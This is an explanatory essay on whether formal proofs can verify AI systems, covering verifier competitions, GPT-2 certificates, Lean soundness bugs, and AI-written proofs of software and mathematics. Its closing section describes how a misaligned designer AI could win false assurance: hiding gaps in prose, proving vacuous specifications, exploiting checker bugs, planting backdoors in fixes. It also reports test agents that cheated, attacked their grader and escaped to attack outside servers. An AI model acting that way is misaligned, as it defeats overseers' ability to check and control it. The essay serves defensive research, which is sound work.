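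An AI wrote Vibecheck, the verifier that came second. Stanley Bak and Doug Wehbe of Stony Brook University had Claude Code build it over two months, mostly with Anthropic's Opus 4.8 model. It settled only 56 fewer questions than the winner, and no one detected any wrong answers. A capable AI that designs other AI systems could presumably build its own verification tools too, and people would then need a way to check the results without trusting the tools.

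### Robust is not the same as harmless

Most of the properties in the table are about local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an input x₀ if it gives the same label to every input near it:

label(x) = label(x₀) whenever no component of x differs from that of x₀ by more than ε

Local robustness means that slight changes to an image don't change how the network classifies it. This property is easy to write down and useful against attackers who make such changes, but it covers only images close to the ones somebody chose. A network can also satisfy it while being wrong, for example by classifying a stop sign and every slightly altered version of it as a speed limit sign.

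The neighbourhoods can also be very small. In one group of 100 properties from the competition, a robot's camera moves slightly and the network must still recognise the object in front of it. The movement can be as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and most robots' cameras move more than that. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 properties, which is still a technical achievement.

The sentence classifiers are the most relevant to harm. One is meant to detect when a user asks whether a chatbot is human, and the other deals with medical questions, where bad advice could hurt someone. An ordinary language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, which a small network then classifies. The proofs cover only the small network. They don't show that the language model will turn a new paraphrase into numbers within the range the proofs cover. Even with this narrow scope, about 61% of the properties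 were false, although the developers had trained the networks to satisfy properties of this kind.

Verifiers can also prove that a property holds in every state of a system, not just near chosen examples. Another group of questions in the competition required this of networks that serve as safety certificates for simple control tasks, much like the barrier certificates that AI systems have written. α,β-CROWN settled all 12 questions, proving half of the properties and disproving the rest. But those systems have two to six variables, their networks have at most a few thousand weights, and someone had already written down the equations and the unsafe states.

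People often don't know which properties to verify in systems that generate text or images. *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* (Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues, 2025) points out that the properties of a generative model are harder to identify and define than those of a classifier, whose output can be compared with a right answer. The same problem arises in specifying harm, and faster verifiers won't solve it.

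### Transformers and language models

Language models are also far larger than any network in the competition. Some have hundreds of billions of weights, more than a thousand times as many as even VGGNet16. The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their designers had replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. Newcomb and Ochoa's *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (2026) reviewed 46 studies from 2020 to mid-2025 and found that verifying large, complex models was a persistent problem.

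Text is also harder to handle than images. A verifier can treat all the images made by slightly changing the pixels of one image as a single box. Prompts consist of separate tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and no obvious box contains all the prompts people care about. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^47 possible prompts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) notes that a verifier that can only run the model, without using its structure, may have to try every one. To do better, the verifier needs a set of prompts with a compact description, such as all prompts that fit a certain pattern.

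The same paper argues against a general limit on how fast a language model's output can change as its input changes. Such limits become looser with each layer. They also stop the model from focusing sharply on a single word, which many tasks require.

Researchers have nevertheless proved some things about parts of GPT-2. The model turns each token into a list of 768 numbers before its first layer. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model's most likely next token could change if each of these numbers moved by up to 0.002. In 45 of 50 cases, they proved that none of the other 19 leading candidates would overtake it. They could prove the same for the whole vocabulary in only 20 of the 50.

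These certificates are weaker than they seem. By the researchers' calibration, changes of this size are at most about 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. The box around a prompt therefore contains no other prompt that a user could type, and running the model once shows what it does with the original. The certificates are also not quite proofs, because they depend on an estimate of the approximation error, which the researchers obtained from samples and doubled for safety. Attacks on GPT-2 and a smaller model produced no counterexample in 450 trials.

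In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) asked how far people can trust the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a language model's layers. For each layer of GPT-2, they proved an upper limit on how much the simplified network's output could differ from what it was supposed to reproduce. The limits cover input changes large enough to replace words with synonyms. Training one simplified network with verification in mind lowered its limit by about 90%.

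They had to verify each layer separately, because verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model". They hope to combine the layer proofs into one, which would require showing that every possible output of one layer lies within the set of inputs assumed for the next. At layer 6, the set they had used was about five times too small. One remedy is to retrain parts of the model so that its layers produce a narrower range of outputs.

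Ladner and Althoff found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next token 21% of the time. Since GPT-2 isn't robust to synonyms, even a perfect verifier couldn't have proved that it is. To prove that a language model behaves consistently, a designer would first have to produce one that does.

Hatfield-Dodds was therefore right that verifying the weights of a large language model is beyond existing tools. In late 2026, those tools could not yet verify all of GPT-2 against realistic changes of wording, and current models are larger and harder to write specifications for. Compact proofs, which use an understanding of how a network works, have so far covered only much smaller transformers.

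### Rounding errors

His other complaint was that proofs often treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact. A common format for neural networks keeps only about seven significant digits, so 100,000,000 + 1 comes out as 100,000,000. Consider this calculation, which a network could easily contain:

g(x) = (x + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 − x

By ordinary algebra, g(x) is 0 for every x, and a proof of this is valid. But if a computer evaluates g(1) from left to right in that format, the first step gives 100,000,000, the second gives 0 and the third gives −1. If a later layer multiplies this result by a million, the network can produce an output that the proof seemed to rule out.

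Rounding errors in ordinary networks are tiny and usually matter only when the output is close to a limit, but a hostile designer could choose weights that make them large. The result can also depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers, so a network may behave differently on another machine.

Verifiers can deal with this by adding the largest possible rounding error to their bounds at every step. PyRAT, which came third in the competition, does so when it runs on ordinary processors. The proof then applies to real hardware, but only if the hardware uses the number format and order of operations that the proof assumes.

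The organisers of the competition have struggled with the same problem. They used to accept a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of violating the property. As Ladner and colleagues explain, this meant that one verifier could prove a property, another could "refute" it, and both could be right under the rules. Since 2026, a counterexample has counted against another team's proof only if it violates the property with no tolerance when the organisers run the network themselves. They still have to choose one version of the software for this, and another version might give a different answer in a very close case.

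### Errors in the verifiers

Verifiers are complicated programs and have bugs. The competition gives 10 points for a right answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. Even so, eight of the 13 verifiers in 2026 gave at least one answer in the main track that counted as wrong. The winner gave one, and three others gave more than 50 each. Not all of these were false proofs, since the verifier with the most errors, 955, had a late bug that garbled its counterexamples.

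False proofs are the more dangerous kind of error, and the competition can't reliably detect them. If one verifier reports a property as proved and nobody finds a counterexample, the competition counts the result as correct. One entry, SobolBox, searches for violations instead of producing proofs, and reports that the property holds if it finds none. Its developer describes such answers as "high-confidence but unsound", but the competition credited it with 204 proved properties.

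Another verifier, ACT, received credit for proving all 200 properties of the vision transformers, while the next best received credit for 123. ACT may have proved them all, but a verifier that returned "proved" every time would have received the same score, because the people who chose the properties had removed nearly all those with known counterexamples. ACT returned ten wrong answers in other groups.

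The organisers now know the answers to some questions beforehand. One group is 100 logic puzzles written as networks, half of which have a solution. Another contains networks with counterexamples planted where the usual searches are unlikely to find them. Such tests can expose bugs in a verifier, but they can't establish that it has none.

A better solution is to make verifiers produce proofs that a simple program can check. For branch and bound, the proof could list the final cases and the straight lines used in each. The checker would confirm that the cases cover every input and that the arithmetic in each is right. The proof that f(x) never exceeds 1.2 has only two cases. Harder properties might need millions, but the checker could still be short. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the competition. The plan for an untrusted designer would need them from the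 start, because people could not trust a verifier that the designer had written.

### Theorems about what no verifier can do

Some people argue that AI safety is impossible to prove even in principle. They usually rely on a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has a given property, if that property depends only on what programs compute and some programs have it while others don't.

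The proof starts by supposing that a perfect checker could tell whether a program ever orders a dose above 10 milligrams. For any program Q, we could write a new one that runs Q, ignores its output and then orders 11 milligrams. The new program breaks the limit if and only if Q finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

Rice's theorem assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory. It rules out only checkers that give a correct yes or no about every program, not those that sometimes return "don't know".

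In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied the same construction to harm, in a paper titled *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. They imagined a program that runs another program and harms humans once that program finishes. A perfect test for harm would reveal whether the other program finishes, so no such test exists. They assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, that running the other program does no harm in itself, and that the test must always reach a correct verdict. Their title claims more than they proved, because a guard that blocks everything it can't clear would contain the system without being a perfect test, although it would also block some harmless actions.

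In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that no AI system can be safe, trusted and an artificial general intelligence (AGI) all at once, even if it is allowed to answer "don't know". They define a system as safe if it never makes a false claim, and as trusted if people assume that it is safe. They define it as an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

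Panigrahy and Sharan's main example is a program G that queries the AI, called A, about whether G always finishes. If A answers yes, G runs forever. Otherwise, G stops. In the simplest version, A always finishes answering and always gives the same answer to the same question. If A is safe, it can't answer yes, because that would make the answer false. So G stops. Anyone who trusts A can use this argument to prove that G finishes, but A can never answer yes. They extend the result to AI systems that answer at random, to planning problems and to finding paths through networks of points. They also show a similar limit for systems that give well-calibrated probabilities.

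The proof is correct, but its definitions are very strict. A system doesn't count as an AGI if it fails on even one program written to trip it up. People would fail a similar test, since someone could write a program that consults them and then does the opposite of what they say. "Safe" here also means truthful rather than harmless. The theorem is close to the Löbian obstacle, because the system would have to rely on its own soundness to solve the problem. The theorem does little to undermine the plan, because people can use a prover that never proves anything false but sometimes fails to find a proof.

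In 2021 Jorge Pérez and colleagues showed that a transformer can imitate any program if its numbers have unlimited precision and it can keep writing and rereading its own output without limit. Rice's theorem then applies to such transformers too. In 2024 Marco Sälzer, Eric Alsmann and Martin Lange proved that no program can always decide whether there is a text that makes a given transformer produce a given answer, when texts can be any length and the transformer's numbers have unlimited precision.

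Limiting the numbers to a fixed number of digits, as real computers do, makes the question decidable. In some cases it is still extremely hard and belongs to a class of problems known to have no fast general solution. Researchers only suspect this of NP-complete problems, such as verifying the aircraft networks.

### Why these limits leave room for proofs

A trained network carries out a fixed number of steps for each input, its numbers have a fixed number of digits, and its input has a maximum length. A program could therefore answer any question about the network's outputs by trying every input. An AI agent that runs the network in a loop may go on indefinitely, but the same argument applies if people limit its steps and memory. So theorems that rely on unlimited time or memory don't apply to the network or to an agent with these limits.

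This answers the objection in principle but offers little practical help. Trying every ten-token prompt on GPT-2 would take 10^47 runs, and real prompts can be thousands of tokens long. Checking them all would take so long that, for anyone deciding whether to switch on an AI, the question might as well be undecidable.

A more useful reply is that nobody has to verify arbitrary systems. Gabriel Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI should be built only from components with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties, and that the system should be required to always come to a stop. Programmers already do something similar when they make every loop repeat a fixed number of times, so that the program is sure to finish, even though no method can tell for every possible program whether it will. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out this plan, because the plan needs only one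 design that comes with a proof, not a test that works for all programs. Architectures that are safe for any weights are one way to get such a design.

The theorems do not rule out a capable system with a short proof of safety. Melo's argument does not show that one exists, however, because the components that are easy to prove things about may be too weak.

There is some evidence that making image-recognition networks easier to verify can make them considerably less accurate. One group of questions in the 2026 competition used networks that researchers had trained to be easy to verify. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set showing ten kinds of object, and ordinary networks label more than 95% of them correctly. One of the specially trained networks labelled 84% of the original images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove for 66% that the label would stay correct if each colour value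 changed by up to 2 steps on a scale of 255. For another network and changes of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%. Even where the proof succeeded, it covered only slightly altered pictures, which is a much weaker guarantee than that a system won't harm anyone.

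## What AI-written proofs of ordinary software have covered

Ordinary code is much easier to prove things about than a trained network, because programmers build it from small parts that each have a purpose. Much of the plan also depends on code. The shields and projection layers that could surround a network are programs, and Tegmark and Omohundro hope to replace the network itself with a program. But in 1997 Necula doubted that anyone could write proofs for realistically large programs.

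For a long time, large machine-checked proofs took people years to write. In 2009 seL4 became the first general-purpose operating system kernel with a formal proof of correctness. The kernel has only about 8,700 lines of C, but its proof took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). A machine-checked proof of the Feit–Thompson theorem, a famous result in algebra, took six years and about 150,000 lines.

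Kleppmann observed in *Prediction* (2025) that such costs had kept formal verification out of most industrial software, even in medical devices and aircraft. He expected AI to make it cheap enough for everyday use. By November 2026, Keles thought this had happened. He wrote that people had stopped asking him how to prove a given property and instead asked what they still couldn't prove.

In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc, Theodore Ehrenborg and colleagues, including Tegmark, released a benchmark of 12,504 formal specifications. They asked language models to write a program for each, together with a proof that the program meets the specification, a task they called vericoding. The models succeeded on 82% of the problems in Dafny, which has an automatic solver for routine steps, but on only 44% in Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, and 27% in Lean. Most of the problems were short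 exercises, but within about a year AI agents were writing proofs in Lean and Rocq about software that millions of people use.

### Turning tests into theorems

The largest of these projects started from existing tests. Google's OSS-Fuzz looks for bugs in open-source software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to see whether any makes it fail. To fuzz a library, developers write a small entry point that passes a string of bytes to the library's functions. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 such libraries. Anthropic did the work with Theorem, a formal methods company.

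Claude's proofs cover 239 fuzz-test entry points. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that, for every input under 64 megabytes, each program must exit normally, without crashing, violating memory safety or failing a check its programmers wrote into it. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

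A fuzz test checks whether a program fails on one input, and the theorem generalizes the test by stating that the program fails on no input. A separate program could therefore convert the tests into specifications, and nobody had to define what an image decoder or a file reader is supposed to do.

A hypothetical bug shows why a proof can succeed where testing fails. A program reads a length n from a file, reserves n + 12 bytes of memory, and writes a 12-byte header there. It stores lengths as 32-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 4,294,967,295. If n is 4,294,967,284, then n + 12 comes out as 0, so the program reserves no memory and writes the header over something else. Only 12 values of n cause an overflow. A test with a random n has about a one in 358 million chance of using one of them, although good fuzzers also try extreme values on purpose. A prover has to show that the header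 always fits, and its failure to do so leads directly to the bug.

While writing the proofs, Claude found and wrote fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, according to OpenNET's Russian-language report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). One was a security flaw in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, that let certain inputs overflow a buffer. Some of the bugs had gone undetected for years even though OSS-Fuzz had already tested these libraries.

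Smith reports in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026) that the proofs come to about 180 million lines of Rocq. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The seL4 team wrote about 10,000 lines per person-year, and at that pace 180 million lines would have taken 18,000 person-years. The comparison is rough because machine-written proofs tend to be wordier than human ones, but even 1,800 person-years would have been infeasible.

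#### What a no-crash proof leaves out

Proving that a program never crashes is a modest result, because the theorem would also hold for a decompression library that always returned an empty file. Claude proved much more about one library, showing that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, complies with the published standard for its data format. This was possible because engineers had written that standard in the 1990s, but most software has no such document.

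The guarantee also depends on a model of the machine. Claude proved properties of programs compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design, and running under a simplified model of Linux. Because the proofs are about the compiled code, a compiler mistake can't make the program differ from what was proved. But most phones and laptops have other kinds of processor, for which the compiler produces different instructions, and the proofs don't cover those versions. They also don't cover library functions that no entry point calls.

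Claude wrote fixes for the programs as well as proofs about them, which would leave a further gap if Claude were hostile. A dishonest prover could make a difficult theorem true by quietly removing the feature that caused the difficulty, or could add a backdoor as part of a "fix". A program with a backdoor can still satisfy a theorem that it never crashes, so people would have to review every code change themselves or prove a stronger property.

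### The security of Signal

Google DeepMind sought to prove stronger properties of a smaller body of code, libsignal. This is the reference implementation of the Signal protocol, which encrypts messages in the Signal app, WhatsApp and Google Messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) presented a team of AI agents that took four weeks to prove several security guarantees for libsignal at the level of machine instructions.

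The agents proved guarantees that cryptographers have studied for years. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a phone's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means that the conversation becomes private again after such a theft, once the two phones agree on fresh keys. The agents also proved authentication, which stops an attacker from posing as one of the two people, and the secrecy of the handshake that starts a conversation.

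The division of labour is close to what the plan for an untrusted designer requires. One AI agent, guided by people, translated Signal's security goals into Lean. Human experts reviewed every specification, according to the DeepMind account that Schneier quotes in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI* (2026). Other agents then searched for proofs on their own. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the approved specification, so an agent could not succeed by proving something easier. Agents then reviewed the result and flagged about 1% of it for a second look by a person.

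The proofs run to about 6.5 million lines of Lean, which people don't have to read because Lean's kernel checks them. Experts do need to read the roughly 26,000 lines that have to be trusted, which contain the specifications and a formal description of the processor's instructions. A commenter on Schneier's blog estimated that a paperback has about 10,000 lines, which would make this part about as long as two or three paperbacks. That is a lot of close reading, but a small group of people can do it.

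The team also tested whether the specification was strong enough to be worth proving. They put two long-fixed bugs back into the code, and the system produced machine-checked proofs that each one violated a security theorem. This is a sensible test, because the faulty versions would probably have satisfied a specification that was too weak. But it covered only two bugs, both already known. The agents found no new vulnerabilities in the current code.

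EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the proofs about Signal cover only a small command-line program linked to libsignal, and only conversations between two people. They leave out key generation, although a phone that produced predictable keys would let an attacker break the encryption.

The proofs also come in two kinds with different assumptions. Symbolic proofs assume that encryption is perfect, so that only someone with the right key can read a message. Computational proofs are more realistic because they treat messages as strings of bits and the attacker as having limited computing power, but they still assume that the basic ciphers are secure. The computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, while the proof that the handshake stays secret from a future attacker with a quantum computer is symbolic.

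Another reader of Schneier's blog objected that secure encryption is worse than nothing if the phone isn't secure. That goes too far, but spyware that copies the screen gets every message without breaking the encryption. The theorems cover what an attacker can learn from the protocol, so they remain true while the spyware is running.

### A specification one line long

Mathematics avoids most of these gaps because a theorem about numbers doesn't depend on a model of a phone, so it gives a good indication of how much proof AI can produce when the specification is settled. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Wiles's proof was 129 pages long and relied on much earlier work. In 2024 mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began writing a version in Lean,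 which they expected to take years.

Claude took 11 days to formalize a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. Anthropic reports that dozens of agents wrote 13 million lines and proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems, of which the finished proof uses 29,500. The result builds on Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, and is more than five times as large. A researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told the agents which part to do next. The agents followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so they were mostly filling in the steps of a proof that people already had.

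The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The team then moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that maps all the theorem statements and their dependencies. An agent could pick an unproved statement from the map and work on it without knowing much about the rest. This kind of work is easy to divide because the kernel can check proofs in any order, no matter how many agents wrote them.

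Nobody is going to read all 13 million lines, so the theorem's statement has to mean what it appears to mean. An AI could in principle define a symbol in an unusual way, so that the statement looked like Fermat's theorem but meant something trivial. To rule this out, a program compared the statement with the one already in Mathlib and confirmed that they match. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

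A designer AI would also have to prove things that nobody has yet proved, even in prose. AI can do this at least in mathematics. Anthropic mentions recent AI-driven work on the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, that produced new mathematics. The company has also found that writing Lean seems to help Claude with new results, because Claude can use partial proofs to check its ideas as it goes. Finding proofs now looks like a smaller obstacle than almost anyone expected when Tegmark and Omohundro proposed their programme in 2023.

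### Where verified software has failed

People have found bugs in verified software for as long as it has existed. In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington reviewed the code of three distributed systems (programs that run on several computers at once) and tested them. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong answers.

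Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Three were in the specifications and two in the verification tools. None was in the protocols the proofs covered. The shim layer is a likely place for trouble because it has to make the proof's assumptions hold. A proof might assume, for example, that the network never delivers the same message twice. If the shim passes on a duplicate, a bank's server could credit the same deposit twice without contradicting the theorem.

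Cryptographic software has had similar problems more recently. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two libraries from CE Labs, a company that advertises their proofs. Nine were in code that the proofs didn't cover. In one case, two versions of the same code used different byte orders for a number, so some messages in Signal's newest encryption scheme could not be decrypted. In another, a counter went back to zero after its largest value, so the software reused a number that it must use only once.

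Kobeissi is a party to a public dispute. His company, Symbolic Software (2026), complains that CE Labs responded with 1,570 words on the strengths and limits of formal verification but left out four of six vulnerabilities, including the two most dangerous. His central point is fair regardless of who behaved better. Every verified system has a boundary between the code with proofs and the code that people merely trust, and users seldom know where it is.

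Even a program with a complete proof runs on other software. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib revealed a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. (This is separate from the kernel that checks proofs.) The theorem about zlib was still true, but an overflow in the runtime can expose a program to attack just as one in its own code can.

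The recent AI projects deal with part of this problem by proving properties of compiled machine code, which takes the compiler out of the trusted base and leaves less unverified code. But the other sources of error that Fonseca's team found remain, and more proofs don't help with any of them. In slides presented at a conference on high-confidence software, Amazon Web Services (2026) reduced them to three questions: whether the specifications match the requirements, whether the formal models match the real systems, and whether the proof infrastructure is sound.

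When an AI does the whole job, it is easy to overlook whether its model matches the code and whether its specification is right. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal model of one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, call this excellent bug-finding but deny that it shows the code is correct. The theorems are about the AI's model of the code and the AI's idea of what the code should do. Tolmach and Klaus have a commercial interest in this point, since their company sells help with modeling and specifying software, but Fonseca's results support it.

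### From code to weights

For ordinary software, the main bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to deciding what to prove. The successful projects all started with an unusually good statement of what to prove. Developers had already written the fuzz tests, cryptographers had defined what it means for a conversation to be secret, and Fermat had stated his theorem.

A team could now expect AI to write most of the proof for the parts of the plan that consist of code, such as the program around a painkiller pump's network or the operating system that keeps an AI inside its computer. Finding loop invariants, which worried Necula, is no longer much of a problem for programs of moderate size.

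Part of the reason is that code divides easily into parts that can be verified separately. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents proved about 5,100 theorems about cryptographic programs in 125,000 lines, or about 25 lines per theorem. Only 14 of the proofs were longer than 500 lines. Each function in a program does a limited job, so an agent can prove a short theorem about it and then ignore how it works inside. In a trained network, nobody knows where one job stops and the next begins, or whether the network divides its work into jobs at all. Even an AI that can write a million lines of proof a day needs to know which lemmas to prove, and nobody has a list of them for a language model.

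Claude could probably prove that the software that runs a language model never crashes, whatever prompt it receives. This software is fairly ordinary code that reads the weights from a file, multiplies large tables of numbers and picks the next word. But it treats the weights as data, so the same proof would hold for a model trained to help terrorists make a virus.

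## Can a misaligned designer win a false assurance?

As far as anyone knows, the AI agents that wrote proofs about Signal and Fermat's Last Theorem were trying to do what people had asked. A misaligned designer might instead look for the easiest way to get an unsafe design accepted. It could hide a gap in a persuasive prose argument, or give a valid proof of a weaker statement than people think it proved. It could exploit a bug in the proof checker. It could also prove exactly what people asked for and do harm in a way that the constraint does not rule out.

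AI agents sometimes attack whatever is judging them. In July 2026, OpenAI gave agents hacking tasks inside a sealed test environment, with the usual safeguards switched off. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that most of the agents cheated to get the answer to their task, and that they attacked the grading program first. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and ran code on dozens of its servers.

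### Gaps in the argument

People can avoid hidden gaps by accepting only formal proofs. This excludes prose arguments. It also excludes heuristic arguments, which a designer can slant by choosing which true facts to mention. The rule has to cover the designer's commentary too, because a designer could attach a flawless proof to an essay about why the theorem makes the system safe, and put the gap in the essay. People should work out what the theorem means from the formal statement alone.

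People checking a formal proof don't have to follow the designer's reasoning. A critic of the machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis objected that the kernel "has checked how the term was assembled, not that the argument holds". *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026) replies that for a formal proof these are the same thing. If the theorem has no hypotheses and a sound kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the axioms, however odd or trivial the definitions used in the proof. People need to read only the final statement and the definitions it depends on.

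### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a short formal statement is easy to misread. One problem from the Putnam, an American mathematics contest, asks for a proof that a function f has an irrational value at 1/2. The formal version contains the expression "f 1/2", which Lean parses as f(1) divided by 2. Here f(1) is a sum that grows without limit, and Lean assigns such sums the value 0, which is rational, so the formal statement is false. An AI system described in *Maestro* (2026) found this error by disproving the statement. It also disproved 21 other benchmark problems, most because of similar errors.

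Those mistakes were found because they made the statements false. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds and nobody notices the mistake. Suppose the designer proves that a painkiller pump never overdoses a patient whose breathing rate is in range, but elsewhere defines "in range" as above 20 and below 8. No rate meets both conditions, so the theorem is true of every pump, including one that always gives the largest dose it can.

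People should therefore write the specification themselves and keep it where the designer can't edit it. Rute (2025) proposed a tool for this in an online discussion among Lean users. One party writes the theorem, an untrusted agent supplies a proof, and the tool checks that the proof establishes exactly that theorem. The Lean community has since released comparator, a program that checks untrusted proofs. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), comparator accepts only a conservative set of axioms and bans a shortcut that would require trusting Lean's whole compiler.

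In the plan, the theorem has to mention the designer's architecture, which people can't write in advance. They can write the rest of the theorem and leave a blank for the architecture, which a program then fills in. The definition of "safe" is still the one that people wrote and read.

A theorem can also describe a system that differs from the real one. The OpenAI agents escaped through a package registry, a service that supplied them with software. The testers had treated the registry as a way to fetch packages, but agents could also make it send requests of its own. Kang and Kim point out that a proof about the testers' model of the environment would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. A designer that knows the real system better than the people who model it could look for differences between the model and the system, so people who know the equipment as well as the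 logic need to read the specification.

### Errors in the checker

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false proof. According to *The Equational Theories Project* (2025), such a bug yields a proof of "False", a proposition that can't be true and from which every other statement follows, so a single soundness bug is enough to make the checker untrustworthy.

Proof assistants have always had soundness bugs, and AI is now good at finding them. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a machine-checked disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture states that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Kumar's disproof was false and relied on a gap in how Lean's kernel checked certain nested data types. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a small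 proof of False and reported it. Lean's developers published a fix an hour later, according to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* reports that the false disproof had also passed nanoda, an independent checker. Nanoda didn't have the same bug, but the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that one proof can exploit a bug in Lean and an unrelated bug in nanoda, as Kumar had demonstrated.

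That was one of five soundness bugs that Lean's developers fixed within two months. The release notes for *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) and *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) describe the other four:

| Fixed in 2026 | What was wrong | Would another safeguard have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| 22 July | A hostile program running alongside the kernel could trick it | Yes, comparator |
| 28 July | The kernel didn't fully check some nested data types | Nanoda, unless the proof also exploited a bug in nanoda |
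| 14 September | The kernel's answer to a question could depend on what it had been asked before | Yes, nanoda |
| 14 September | The kernel skipped a check when it should have rejected a term | Not nanoda, which had the same bug, but probably another checker, lean4lean |
| 14 September | A counter used to manage memory could overflow | Yes, any checker not built on Lean's runtime |

Patrick Hulin found the first of these with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, and Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found the last three with the company's internal models. The developers also added checks, so the kernel now examines some of the rules it generates. Triggering any of the three September bugs required a deliberately constructed input. The bugs hardly matter to mathematicians who check their own work, but the plan depends on checking proofs from an author who may construct such inputs.

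Programs other than the kernel can also fail. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, released in 2025, one proof-search command could report success on a theorem the kernel had never checked. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to mark a nonsensical proof as correct (*A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, 2026). Lean 4.34.0 fixed the flaw, which was in a function that extracts pieces of text. That release also blocks old versions of an outside library for large numbers, because their bugs could lead to false results. A checker can in principle be a few hundred lines long, but the checkers people use for large proofs have a much larger trusted base.

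Kang and Kim suggest checking each proof again with an independent program, proving the checker correct, or keeping the checker small enough for people to read. The bugs above show why more than one of these precautions is needed. A second checker helps much less if its developers copied the first one's logic, including its mistakes. An AI that is rewarded whenever a checker accepts its proof may learn to exploit a bug without any larger plan to deceive, so *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* recommends the strictest possible checks during training too.

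Even a perfect checker would rely on the axioms being consistent. Kang and Kim show that if they are, a typical safety theorem proved from them is true. Suppose a theory proves that a program never breaks a rule, but the program does break it. The run in which that happens is a finite computation, so the theory can also prove that the run occurs, which makes the theory inconsistent. People choose the axioms, and mathematicians have studied the standard ones for a century, so a misaligned designer would have a far better chance of winning a false assurance by other means than by exploiting an inconsistency in them.

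### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Even with a flawless checker, a designer that satisfies the right theorem can still do harm that the theorem doesn't forbid. A cap on the pump's dose doesn't stop its network from withholding the drug from one particular patient. Inspecting the delivered network may not reveal such behaviour. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can leave a flaw in it that no efficient test will detect.

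Goldwasser and colleagues describe a bank that buys a system for approving loans. The system passes every test of accuracy, yet anyone who knows the seller's secret can get a loan by changing a few insignificant details of the application. Their proof that such a backdoor can be hidden covers any model if the testers can only run it. For two simple kinds of network, it holds even if the testers have the weights and the training data. The proof hasn't been extended to large language models with visible weights, but it is a warning against trusting a search that finds no backdoor.

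The theorem also limits neural network verification. If a training method always produces networks that are robust at every input, and someone can plant undetectable flaws with that method, then some networks look exactly like the robust ones even though every input has a close neighbour that they get wrong. An efficient verifier that could prove the good networks robust would tell the two kinds apart, which the theorem rules out.

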